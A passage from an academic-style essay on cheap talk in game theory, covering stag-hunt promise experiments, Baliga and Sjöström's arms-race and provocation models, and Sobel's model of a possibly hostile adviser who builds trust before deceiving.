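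The negative result can fail when both players speak. In one of their examples, each firm gains 1 from the other's investment and has a cost of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, here called "certain", and all other firms send another, "maybe". Firms with a cost of 10 invest if the two messages match, and firms with a cost of 90 invest only if both are "certain". Saying "maybe" gives a firm a 1/2 chance that the other will invest. Saying "certain" gives it only a 1/3 chance, but it then knows whether the other will invest. A firm with a cost of 90 needs to be at least 90% sure before investing, so it says "certain". A firm with a cost of 110 wants the other to invest as often as possible, so it says "maybe".

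These results apply when some speakers won't cooperate, as when a rival would attack no matter what it expected the other side to do. They don't show how ordinary people play Aumann's original game, in which everyone knows that both players would prefer to cooperate.

### What happened in Barcelona

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the argument with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main treatment, one player in each pair marked A or B, the cooperative action, on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". The other player saw the slip, and then both chose an action. The payoffs were ten times Aumann's, in pesetas, except that a player who cooperated alone received 50, 10 or 0 depending on the version. The lower this payoff, the more confident a player had to be that her partner would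 cooperate before it was worth cooperating herself.

| Payoff for cooperating alone | Confidence needed | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% |
| 0 | 88% | 17% | 86% |

Senders announced cooperation in 315 of 330 plays, or 95%, and both players then cooperated in 282 of those. After such an announcement, senders and receivers each cooperated 94% of the time. The size of the risk made no detectable difference. Without messages, joint cooperation started at around 30% and soon fell to about 10%.

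Charness used a prisoner's dilemma, played in the same way, to check whether the students felt bound by what they had written. In that game, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative, and both players cooperated in 2 of 90 plays. So people were willing to break written promises and to ignore those they received.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, using the version in which cooperating alone paid 10. Senders chose their action first and then marked a slip saying what they had chosen, and receivers knew the order. Senders claimed to have cooperated in 147 of 180 plays, or 82%, but only 57% of those claims were true. Both players cooperated in 68 of the 147 plays, or 38% of all 180.

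Cooperation varied widely around these averages. Charness used only six sets of six people in this treatment and kept the sets separate. Two sets cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. When each set counts as one observation, cooperation was significantly lower than when the message came first, but not significantly higher than with no messages. A test that treats every choice as independent does find more cooperation than without messages, but it overstates the evidence because people in the same set influenced one another.

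### A weaker effect in Manchester

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got a very different result from students in Manchester. Both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer, before choosing. In every version, joint cooperation paid 1,000 points each and cooperating alone paid nothing. The versions differed in what the safe action paid:

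| | Safe action, partner cooperates | Safe action, partner plays safe | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game I | 800 | 800 | 2% | 70% |
| Game II | 900 | 700 | 5.5% | 18.5% |

In Game I, a player who intends to play safe doesn't care what her partner does, so she has no reason to lie. Game II has the structure of Aumann's game. Without messages, people played the two games in much the same way. When they could send messages, more than 80% of announcements in both games were promises to cooperate. But when both players made that promise, both kept it in 137 of 148 cases in Game I and only 32 of 130 in Game II.

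Game II also requires slightly more confidence in one's partner, 87.5% compared with 80%. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since Charness varied the required confidence over a wider range and saw no effect.

In a third game, Clark and colleagues paid players who played safe 900 if their partner also played safe and 700 if not, which gave anyone intending to play safe a reason to say so. Promises to cooperate were now self-signalling, and in 18 of the 25 cases where both players made them, both kept them. But only about half of all announcements were promises to cooperate, and most pairs settled on the safe outcome, which paid nearly as much as cooperating.

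Charness reran Game II in Barcelona with one-way written messages. All 120 senders promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 101 cases, or 84%, so the payoffs alone can't account for the Manchester result. The remaining differences between the experiments include the number of players who sent messages, the use of computers and the students who took part.

Later evidence suggests that adding a second speaker can raise or lower cooperation. For *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) recruited 136 people online, about 20 for each treatment. In the last five of 15 rounds, both players cooperated 20% of the time without messages, 90% with one-way messages and 51% with two-way messages. In an earlier experiment on Game I by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, the corresponding figures were 0%, 53% and 90%. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of the experiments, Agranov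 concludes that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs, while the results for two-way messages vary more.

Part of the reason may be that two speakers can contradict each other. In Agranov's two-way treatment, both players proposed cooperation in only 62% of pairs, and people cooperated only when both had proposed it. But in Game II, most pairs in which both players had promised to cooperate still failed to do so, which contradictory messages can't explain.

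Talk also helps much less when only one player would gain from cooperation. In Agranov's version with unequal payoffs, messages raised joint cooperation from 2% to 27% or 28%. Receivers still mostly followed the messages, but fewer than half of the one-way messages proposed cooperation.

In *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, McDaniel (2011) told only one player whether the pair was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Being able to talk helped that player only when cooperation in the stag hunt was relatively safe. But a promise was also self-signalling only in the safer stag hunt, so the experiment can't separate the effects of risk and credibility.

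### Why people kept their promises

Charness's counts also make it possible to work out how well an announcement distinguished the senders who cooperated from those who defected:

| Treatment | Cooperators who announced cooperation | Defectors who announced cooperation | Share of those announcements that were true | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message first | 99% | 63% | 94% | 86% |
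| Message first, Game II payoffs | 100% | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| Action first | 99% | 66% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 78% | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and defectors announced cooperation equally often, so the likelihood ratio was about 1, and the announcements did no good. With the Game II payoffs, every sender announced cooperation, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, as Aumann's argument implies. Yet 89% of those senders cooperated, while 19% of choices in the same game were cooperative in the Manchester sessions without messages.

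Aumann was therefore right that a promise anyone would make can't identify who is sincere, but he was wrong to conclude that it couldn't affect the outcome. His conclusion follows if speakers have already decided what to do, but in Barcelona the chance to make a promise seems to have changed their decisions. Comparing the treatment where the message came first with the one where the action came first supports this. Defectors lied about equally often in both, and the likelihood ratio was about 1.5 in each, though only 30 senders defected when the message came first. Announcements were more reliable in that treatment because far more senders cooperated.

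Receivers cooperated after 94% of promises, which was often enough in every version of the game that a sender who expected it would do best to promise cooperation and then cooperate. This doesn't fully explain why timing mattered, because a sender who acts before sending her message can also foresee that she will promise cooperation and that the receiver will see the promise before choosing. Charness suggests that the reversed order makes people notice how much the sender gains from being believed.

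A dislike of lying could also have had an effect, but it can't have been strong in most defectors. Nearly two thirds of defectors in the stag hunt lied, even though they gained only 10 pesetas, about seven US cents, if the receiver believed them.

Even a tiny preference for honesty can have large effects if people reason only a few steps ahead. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) apply the level-k model to Aumann's payoffs and assume that people tell the truth whenever lying would gain them nothing. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random regardless of her message, so she hunts rabbits and, having no reason to lie, says so. A level-1 listener believes what she hears. A level-2 speaker expects to face such a listener, so she promises to hunt stag and does. A level-2 listener who hears that promise takes it to be honest and hunts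 stag too. Without the preference for honesty, messages have no effect in the model.

The model explains why a promise can reassure a listener, but it doesn't fit all the data. One-way speakers in the model never break their promises, but 6% of Charness's senders did. Speakers in the model also choose their message and action as a single plan, so the order in which they choose the two shouldn't matter. The model also implies that two-way messages usually lead to higher payoffs than one-way messages in this game. They did in Cooper and colleagues' experiment but not in Agranov's.

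A promise may work partly by drawing both players' attention to the better outcome, which then becomes the obvious choice, but receivers must also have cared whether the announcement was likely to be true. They cooperated after 94% of announcements when the message came first and only 56% when the action came first, even though the announcements drew attention to the same outcome. Clark and colleagues suggested a more direct test of whether drawing attention is enough. They proposed replacing "I intend to choose Red", the cooperative action in their games, with "I want you to choose Red", which points to the same outcome without promising anything.

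Aumann's prediction can still come true where people don't trust such promises. In Game II in Manchester, a player whose partner had also promised to cooperate could expect cooperation only about half the time, far too rarely to make cooperating her better choice. Her best strategy was therefore to promise to cooperate and then play safe.

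## Two rivals who fear each other

Artemis and Calliope know each other's payoffs, so each knows that the other would hunt stag if she felt safe. Rival governments often know less. A government that wants peace may still arm because its neighbour might be aggressive, and the neighbour may arm for the same reason.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model two leaders who decide at the same moment whether to arm or hold back. Arming stands for any aggressive step, such as sending troops into disputed territory. Each leader's own payoffs are:

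| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| She arms | −c | µ − c |
| She holds back | −d | 0 |

Here c is a leader's cost of arming, d is her loss if only her rival arms, and µ is her gain if only she arms. d is larger than µ. Both leaders know d and µ, but each knows only her own c.

A leader whose c is below µ is an aggressor, who arms no matter what she expects her rival to do. A leader whose c is between µ and d wants to arm if her rival arms and to stay unarmed if her rival does. If two leaders each knew that the other's c was in this middle range, they would be playing a stag hunt.

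Suppose that each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, that d is 1.2 and that µ is 0.01. Then only one leader in 100 is an aggressor. The other 99 would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

### How fear spreads

If a leader thinks her rival will arm with probability p, she expects (1 − p)µ − c from arming and −pd from holding back. She therefore arms if

c < µ + p(d − µ)

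which in the example is 0.01 + 1.19p.

She knows that aggressors will arm, so p is at least 0.01, which is enough to make any leader with a cost below 0.0219 arm. But her rival can work this out too, so p is at least 0.0219, and everyone with a cost below 0.036 arms. At the next step the cutoff is 0.053. It passes 0.30 at the tenth step and 0.79 at the fifteenth, and by the seventeenth it is above 1, so every leader arms. The chance of peace is zero, although both leaders would be better off if neither armed. If µ is 0.0001, so that only one leader in 10,000 is an aggressor, the chain takes 41 steps, but every leader still arms.

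The result depends on d, the loss from being caught unarmed. If d were 0.8 instead of 1.2, leaders with arming costs above 0.8 would not arm even against a rival who was certain to. The chain would then stop at a cost of about 0.048, and the chance of peace would be 91%.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) give the general condition in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, where F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost is at most c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, even the smallest positive µ makes everyone arm. If low-cost leaders are rare enough to break this condition, the chain can stop partway when µ is small. The distrust also has to be mutual. If everyone knew that one leader had a high cost, her rival would have little to fear from her, and both could usually hold back.

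### Why the leaders in the middle say "Hawk"

If the leaders can talk before they choose, Aumann's objection seems to apply here too: each leader wants her rival to hold back, no matter what she plans to do herself, so all of them should say whatever sounds most reassuring.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can't prevent an arms race if leaders with low costs are supposed to say "Hawk" and leaders with high costs "Dove". A leader who admits to having low costs gives her rival a reason to arm, so the leaders with the lowest costs would rather say "Dove" too.

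What does work is for only the leaders in the middle to say "Hawk":

| Leader | Cost in the example | Share of leaders | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.153 | 15.3% | "Dove" |
| Fairly tough | 0.153 to 0.205 | 5.2% | "Hawk" |
| Peaceable | Above 0.205 | 79.5% | "Dove" |

If both leaders say "Hawk", neither arms. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", peaceable leaders don't arm, but very tough ones do.

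If a leader says "Dove", her rival holds back 79.5% of the time, but after two "Doves" she can't tell whether he will. If she says "Hawk", he holds back only 5.2% of the time, but she always knows what he will do and can match it. Very tough leaders will arm anyway, so they care mostly about keeping their rivals unarmed and say "Dove". Peaceable leaders also say "Dove", because they find arming expensive and would end up doing it nearly every time if they said "Hawk". The fairly tough leaders in between care most about matching their rivals, so they say "Hawk". Firms in Baliga and Morris's investment game sorted themselves in a similar way when they chose between saying "certain" and "maybe".

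In this equilibrium, aggressors never say "Hawk", even though the word sounds hostile. A leader who says it must therefore prefer peace to arming alone, so two leaders who have both said it can trust each other.

### Finding the two cut-offs

Let T, M and P be the shares of very tough, fairly tough and peaceable leaders. A leader with cost c can follow one of three plans:

- She says "Hawk" and then matches her rival. She arms unless he is fairly tough too, so she expects −(1 − M)c.
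- She says "Dove" and arms whatever happens. She always pays c and gains µ against peaceable rivals, so she expects −c + Pµ.
- She says "Dove" and holds back if her rival does the same. She arms only against fairly tough rivals, and very tough ones catch her unarmed, so she expects −Mc − Td.

Call the lower cut-off L and the upper one U. A leader at L must be indifferent between saying "Hawk" and saying "Dove" with the intention of arming:

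ML = Pµ

By saying "Hawk" she saves the cost of arming against fairly tough rivals, and gives up the gain from catching peaceable ones unarmed. A leader at U must be indifferent between saying "Hawk" and saying "Dove" sincerely:

(1 − 2M)U = Td

By saying "Hawk" she arms more often, but no rival ever catches her unarmed.

With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, T is L, M is U − L and P is 1 − U. The equations become

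(U − L)L = 0.01(1 − U)

(1 − 2U + 2L)U = 1.2L

and the best solution for peace is L ≈ 0.153 and U ≈ 0.205. Both leaders are peaceable 63.2% of the time and both are fairly tough 0.3% of the time, so the chance of peace rises from zero to about 0.63. In another 24% of cases a very tough leader arms against a peaceable one who trusted her, and in the remaining 12% both arm.

### How "Dove" stops the chain

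Hearing "Dove" hardly changes what a leader thinks of her rival. The probability that he is peaceable rises from 79.5% to 83.9%, and the probability that he is very tough also rises, from 15.3% to 16.2%. Peaceable and very tough leaders both always say "Dove", so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, and she learns only that he isn't fairly tough.

That is enough to stop the spread of fear. A leader who thinks there is a 16.2% chance that her rival will arm should arm herself if her cost is below 0.202. But every leader who says "Dove" has a cost either below 0.153 or above 0.205. The very tough leaders, with costs below 0.153, were going to arm anyway, and the peaceable ones, with costs above 0.205, still have no reason to. Without talk, the leaders with costs just above 0.153 would have armed next, which would have frightened leaders with higher costs.

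Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can remove the risk that peaceful leaders take, because an aggressor will never reveal herself if that would lead her rival to arm. Everyone still does better with cheap talk than without it. For instance, a leader with a cost of 0.5 loses 0.21 on average instead of 0.5.

But the leaders might not settle on this equilibrium. They could still babble, in which case everyone arms. The two equations also have another solution, with cut-offs of about 0.010 and 0.498. Nearly half of all leaders then say "Hawk", and the chance of peace is only 0.49.

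Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels for all three groups. They describe Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 as a sincere "Dove" message, and Hitler's 1935 agreement to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one as an insincere one. Their "Hawk" is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because leaders in the model sometimes arm and sometimes hold back after either message, so any combination of words and actions would have fitted.

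### What more distrust does

In the example, µ is also the share of leaders who are aggressors. Raising it makes leaders more suspicious of each other and also makes arming alone more tempting. Without talk the chance of peace is zero in every row of this table:

| µ | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Chance of peace with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.85 |
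| 0.01 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.202 | 0.305 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.210 | 0.362 | 0.43 |
| 0.08 | 0.171 | 0.435 | 0.39 |

Even a small increase in distrust makes talk much less effective. With one aggressor in 10,000, talk almost eliminates the arms race, but with one in 100 it fails more than a third of the time. Just before µ reaches about 0.082, this way of talking still produces peace 39% of the time. Above that value it stops working altogether, because no pair of cut-offs satisfies both equations. Talk therefore helps most when rivals already have good reason to trust each other and only the chain of fear drives them to arm. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator could help when distrust is greater.

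### When only one side speaks

"Hawk" is worth saying because the speaker also hears from her rival and learns what he will do. If only she talks, she learns nothing, and her message can only affect how likely he is to cooperate.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a conflict of this kind between two groups that meet generation after generation. Each group is permanently either normal or bad. Bad groups always fight, while normal groups prefer peace if they expect it from the other group. At each meeting, an older member of one group can send a message to a younger member of the other. The older member has a single, unreliable memory of how the other group behaved last time.

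Baliga and Morris's argument about a single speaker applies here because every sender, normal or bad, wants the listener to cooperate. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore find that every equilibrium is babbling when messages are free.

They also claim that letting both sides speak, for any finite number of rounds, does not make free talk informative. This is harder to accept because they suggest in the same paper that a reply from the listener could make it informative, citing Baliga and Sjöström's model.

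Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that very small differences in how much a message reduces each sender's payoff can restore some information. If a friendly message reduces the payoff of a normal sender with a reassuring memory slightly less than anyone else's, then only that sender uses it in their proposed equilibrium. The listener sometimes cooperates when he hears it, but he must do so rarely enough that other senders would not gain by sending it.

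But their proof has a gap when the costs are tiny. The listener then cooperates so rarely that even the normal sender would do better to fight, and if the listener expected that, he would never cooperate. The argument works if the costs are high enough for the listener to cooperate more often, but this result is weaker than the one they state.

Most of their paper is about messages with a substantial cost, which sometimes leak to the public. If a leak shows that a peace offer led to peace, everyone learns that neither group is bad, since bad groups always fight. Later generations can then stay at peace permanently. If a leak shows that an offer failed, later generations of each group may fight because they expect the other group to. This can happen even when both groups are normal, so a failed public offer can do lasting harm that a private one would not.

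### Fear of a shared fact

Leaders may also be unsure about something that affects them both, such as whether current weapons favour whoever attacks first. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if attackers have the advantage and in a stag hunt if defenders do. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance, and higher readings indicate a greater advantage for defence.

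They show that under certain conditions neither country ever cooperates, however accurate its reading and however strongly it favours defence. Suppose a country will cooperate only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Take the lowest reading at which either country would cooperate. A country with that reading thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's reading is lower, in which case the other will defect. It is therefore at most 50% sure that the other will cooperate, so it defects. This means there can be no lowest reading at which a country cooperates, so neither country cooperates at any reading.

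Even if both countries are certain that they are in a stag hunt, and each is certain that the other is certain, some doubt always remains further along the chain of what each thinks the other thinks. That doubt is enough to prevent cooperation.

Acharya and Ramsay then add free messages and find three cases in which they don't help:

- In a version where the balance can take only separate values, no exchange of messages makes any difference.
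- In two versions where it varies smoothly, messages from one side make no difference, however many different messages that side can choose from.
- In those same two versions, two-way talk doesn't help if each side has only two possible messages and needs to be more than 7/8 sure of the other before cooperating. Artemis needed the same 7/8 in the stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström's leaders also had only two messages each, and talk helped them a great deal. But one leader's costs were unrelated to the other's, and fairly tough leaders and peaceable ones placed different values on knowing what their rivals would do. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the countries' readings are estimates of the same fact, and Acharya and Ramsay say that this removes the differences in incentives that made talk informative.

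So whether talk can help depends partly on what the rivals fear. Talk can sort them by motive if each fears the other's motives, but there may be nothing useful to sort if both fear that the situation rewards whoever strikes first. Acharya and Ramsay think the second kind of fear fits the start of the First World War but not the Second. They don't show that talk is always useless in such cases, and they leave open whether richer two-way messages could work. In their model, countries can also cooperate without talking if they need less than 50% confidence.

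### An extremist who wants a conflict

Baliga and Sjöström also consider messages from a third party, an extremist in country A who enjoys aggression and wants A's leader to arm. He knows how much arming would cost her. Before the two countries' leaders act, he publicly says "Hawk" or "Dove", while the leaders themselves say nothing. "Hawk" could stand for any provocation. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to spark the Second Intifada.

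The leaders know what the extremist wants, so it might seem that they should ignore him. To see why they don't, take the example with d = 0.8, in which peace has a 91% chance if nobody speaks. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for this case gives the following equilibrium:

| Extremist's message | When he sends it | A's leader arms if her cost is | B's leader arms if his cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
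| "Hawk" | Her cost is between 0.305 and 0.642 | Below 0.642 | Below 0.8 |
| "Dove" | Her cost is anything else | Below 0.305 | Below 0.373 |

The extremist provokes only when doing so will change what A's leader does. When B's leader hears "Hawk", he concludes that A's leader is about to arm, and he arms too unless his cost is above 0.8. She therefore expects him to arm with 80% probability, which is enough to make her arm. Neither leader can safely ignore the provocation if the other will react to it.

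The extremist's "Dove" is also bad news, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader is either so peaceful that a provocation wouldn't work or so hawkish that she doesn't need one. He now thinks there is a 46% chance she will arm, compared with about 5% without the extremist. Overall, the chance of peace falls from 91% to 22%.

The extremist's message, like talk between rivals, separates leaders in the middle from the rest, but it has the opposite effect. When the fairly tough leaders identified themselves in talk between rivals, the peaceable ones had less to fear. The extremist singles out leaders who would have held back without him, so when he doesn't provoke, the remaining leaders are a more dangerous mix. The argument assumes that he knows the leader's cost. Baliga and Sjöström add that nobody has worked out how far the two leaders could undo the damage by talking to each other.

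### Keeping an arsenal unclear

A government can also choose to say nothing about its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström model a large country that may attack a small one. The small country chooses how much to spend on a weapons programme, which may fail. The large country can see how much the small country spends but not whether the programme worked. The small country can prove the truth by showing its weapons or letting in inspectors, and it can't fake the proof. Its silence is therefore a case of withheld evidence rather than cheap talk.

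Secrecy has no effect if the small country knows what the large one wants, because the large country can then infer whether the small one is armed. A greedy attacker wants the small country's resources but is deterred by weapons, so an armed country would show its weapons, and one that showed nothing must be unarmed. A fearful attacker wants to destroy weapons before terrorists get them, so an unarmed country would invite inspectors in, and one that refused must be armed.

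But the small country may not know which kind of attacker it faces. Suppose a greedy attacker strikes if the chance that the small country has weapons is below 30%, a fearful one strikes if it is above 60%, and the two types are equally likely. The small country can fund a programme with exactly a 30% chance of success and never reveal the result. The greedy attacker is then just deterred, and the fearful one isn't frightened enough to strike, so neither attacks. If compulsory inspections revealed the result, the small country would face an attack half the time, from the fearful type if it was armed and from the greedy type if it wasn't.

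Baliga and Sjöström use Saddam Hussein as their real example. He had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he didn't reveal the truth at either time. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose stated purpose was to remove such weapons, shows how hiding the truth can fail. No level of doubt will deter both types of rival if the fearful type attacks at a lower chance of weapons than it takes to deter the greedy type.

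### Threats in the laboratory

A threat is harder to believe than an offer of peace, since a weak defender gains by sounding tough. Even so, Trager (2010) finds in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about its intentions. In Trager's model, a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm.

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested threats in a game where threats should have had no effect. A defender faces eight challengers one after another. Each challenger decides whether to enter, and the defender then decides whether to fight. One defender in three is strong and prefers to fight. The others are weak and would rather give in, but they have a reason to fight early challengers because later ones see what the defender did.

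The participants played five times without messages. They then played again with defenders able to tell each challenger privately whether they would fight. Later challengers never saw the message, so a defender couldn't gain a reputation for keeping her word. In equilibrium every defender threatens to fight, the threat has a likelihood ratio of 1, and challengers ignore it. In the experiment they didn't:

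| Challenger | Entered, no messages | Entered after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 38% |
| Second, after the defender had fought the first | 26% | 12% |
| Second, after the first had stayed out | 100% | 52% |
| Any later one, after the defender had given in | 95% | 85% |

The effect faded once challengers could judge a defender by her past actions. In the later rounds, challengers facing a defender who had never given in were slightly more likely to enter if she threatened them.

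Defenders also changed their own behaviour. In the first round, they were on average 16% more likely to fight after making a threat than they had been without messages, although this comparison includes only 16 people and narrowly misses statistical significance. Among defenders who had already given in once, the share who fought rose from under 3% to 17%. As with the promises in Barcelona, sending a message seems to have affected what the sender did next, even though nearly everyone sent it.

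Challengers were right to take early threats seriously, but they should have stayed out even without them. In equilibrium, even a weak defender fights the first challenger, so entry rates of 83% and 38% were both too high. Tingley and Walter suggest that threats deterred entry by showing that the defender understood the game. They also mention a dislike of lying and a wish to be consistent, but their design can't separate these explanations. Some of the change in entry may also have come from practice, since everyone played without messages first.

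In a University of Birmingham thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race more directly. The 160 participants each played once, with 20 pairs in each of four treatments. The treatments varied whether the payoffs should make fear spread to everyone and whether the players could exchange written messages before choosing.

Without messages, people armed about as often under payoffs that should have made fear spread as under payoffs that should not have. Twenty pairs per treatment is too few to rule out a modest difference, but the theory predicts a large one, with everybody arming when fear spreads. People may not follow the chain of reasoning far enough. In the example with 1% aggressors, leaders who stopped after two steps would arm only if their cost were below 0.036, and there would be no general arms race.

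Khan concludes that talk reduced arming, although one passage in the thesis reports the significant difference in the opposite direction. Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't confirm that people sort themselves as the theory says. The players could write whatever they liked, so a plain promise to hold back may have worked as it did in the stag hunt experiments.

Khan also ran two experiments on provocation, in which a third party recommended an action to the players. In some treatments more people chose the aggressive action after a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests the players may have ignored the recommendations, or holding back may have looked like the safe choice. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provocation works only because each leader expects the other to react to it, so it would fail among players who expected each other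 to ignore it.

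## An adviser whose loyalty is in doubt

The minister in Kivinen and Kuzmics's model always knew her official's bias, so she learned nothing about him from his lies. A listener who doesn't know whose side her adviser is on can learn about him each time she checks what he said, so he has a reputation to protect.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser who is either a friend or an enemy of the listener. A friend wants what she wants and always tells her the truth, while an enemy wants her to get things as wrong as possible. The adviser and the listener meet repeatedly, and after each round she finds out whether his statement was true.

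Suppose a commander has to defend two mountain passes. The attack is equally likely to come through the north or the south, and an informant knows which. The commander thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the informant is a friend. She can divide her troops, and her loss is the square of the share she sends to the wrong pass, so the best share for each pass is the probability of an attack there. If the informant is an enemy, he gains whatever she loses.

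### Why she can't just do the opposite

If enemies always lied, the informant's report would be true only 30% of the time, so on hearing "north" the commander would send 70% of her troops south. But then an enemy could do more harm by telling the truth. If enemies always told the truth, she would believe every report, and an enemy would want to lie.

In a single round, the only equilibrium is the point where she has no reason to lean either way. If enemies tell the truth with probability t, a report must be true exactly half the time:

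0.30 + 0.70t = 0.50

This gives t = 2/7, so an enemy tells the truth about 29% of the time. When the commander hears "north", she still thinks both passes equally likely. She splits her troops evenly and loses 0.25, the same as if she had no informant. Since she ignores the report, an enemy doesn't mind whether he lies, and a friend who tells the truth can't get her to act on it.

Believing the opposite of what a source reports works only if he always lies or doesn't realize that the listener distrusts him. An enemy who knows he is under suspicion mixes in enough truth that the listener gains nothing by believing his reports or by reversing them.

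His report doesn't change her trust in him either. Friends and enemies both say "north" half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her trust stays at 0.30. Her trust changes only after the attack, when she can compare the report with what happened. A friend's report is always true and an enemy's is true two times in seven, so a true report has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises her trust to 0.60. A false report lowers it to zero. If she could never check his reports, her trust would stay at 0.30 however many he made.

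The same calculation for other levels of trust gives:

| Trust before | How often an enemy tells the truth | How often reports are true | Trust after a true report | Trust after a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 29% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 9% | 50% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 70% | 1 | 0 |

When trust is above one half, the commander leans towards believing the informant even if every enemy lies. Enemies then always lie, but the report is still useful to her because most informants are friends.

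### Saving trust and spending it

An enemy who expects to report again may want to tell the truth for a while. Suppose there are two attacks, and the second matters five times as much as the first. If trust starts at 0.30, the enemy tells the truth in the first round about 38% of the time, compared with 29% if he weren't going to report again. A true first report raises trust to 0.53, so the commander is slightly inclined to believe the second report, in which the enemy always lies.

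An enemy adviser can't gain more by telling the truth more often. If enemies told the truth more than 43% of the time in the first round, a true report would be too weak as evidence of friendship to raise the commander's trust to one half. She would then ignore the second report, and the enemy would gain nothing from having helped her in the first round.

If trust starts at 0.70, an enemy always tells the truth in the first round. The commander believes him, sends all her troops to the right pass and loses nothing. In the second battle, which matters more, he lies and she sends 70% of her troops to the wrong pass. His honesty in the first round kept her from finding him out earlier, but her trust stayed at 0.70 because a friend would have told the truth too.

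Soviet intelligence faced a similar problem in the Second World War. The Germans gained control of part of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios running. At first they sent Moscow some accurate and important information, apparently to maintain trust in the network until they needed it for a deception.

Experimenters in Paris tested a version of Sobel's game on 417 people, mostly students, between 2007 and 2019. Each sender and receiver played 20 rounds together, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In the main sessions, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth. After each round, the receiver learned whether the message had been true.

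In equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders would tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth round, but 28% actually did. They earned 361 points on average over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. In equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

The tactic worked because receivers didn't become more careful when the stakes rose. In equilibrium, a receiver who has heard only true messages should put the chance of a lie at about 8% in the fourth round and 35% in the fifth. The receivers' guesses implied about 29% in the fifth round, hardly different from the fourth. In that round, a receiver who had heard four true messages was more likely to be facing a human about to lie than an honest computer.

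Receivers may have wrongly assumed that human senders were equally likely to lie in every round. The experimenters had told them that human senders lied half the time overall. If a receiver applies that rate to each round, every true message doubles the odds that the sender is a computer. Those odds start at 1 to 4 and reach 4 to 1 after four true messages, which leaves only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. She is using Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong likelihoods. Among receivers who had seen no lie by the fifth round, 57% had grown steadily more trusting through that round, and 24% had grown more trusting and then turned cautious. The receivers who turned cautious earned more than those who kept growing more trusting.

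The main sessions may exaggerate how easy people are to deceive, because receivers didn't know that human senders profited from misleading them. In other sessions receivers did know, and 19% of human senders used the tactic. It paid well with their first two partners, but with the last three it didn't pay significantly more than lying earlier. The theory also poorly predicted when people would use the tactic. Making the fifth round count ten times as much should have made it more common, but the rate fell to 19%. Halving the share of computers should have roughly halved the rate, but it barely changed.

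### When a false report may be an honest mistake

In Sobel's model, one false statement ends all trust, because a friend never makes one. Real friends are sometimes wrong, however, and *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose private information is unreliable. Its examples are company insiders and financial gurus, who can move a share's price by announcing what they claim to know about it.

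Suppose the commander's informant has correct information only 80% of the time, and consider a single round again. When trust is 0.30, an enemy must still report the opposite of what he believes five times in seven to make his reports useless. But some of his lies are now accidentally true, and some of a friend's honest reports are false.

| | Informant always knows | Informant is right 80% of the time |
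|---|---|---|
| Trust after a true report | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Trust after a false report | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average trust afterwards in a friend | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average trust afterwards in an enemy | 0.17 | 0.25 |

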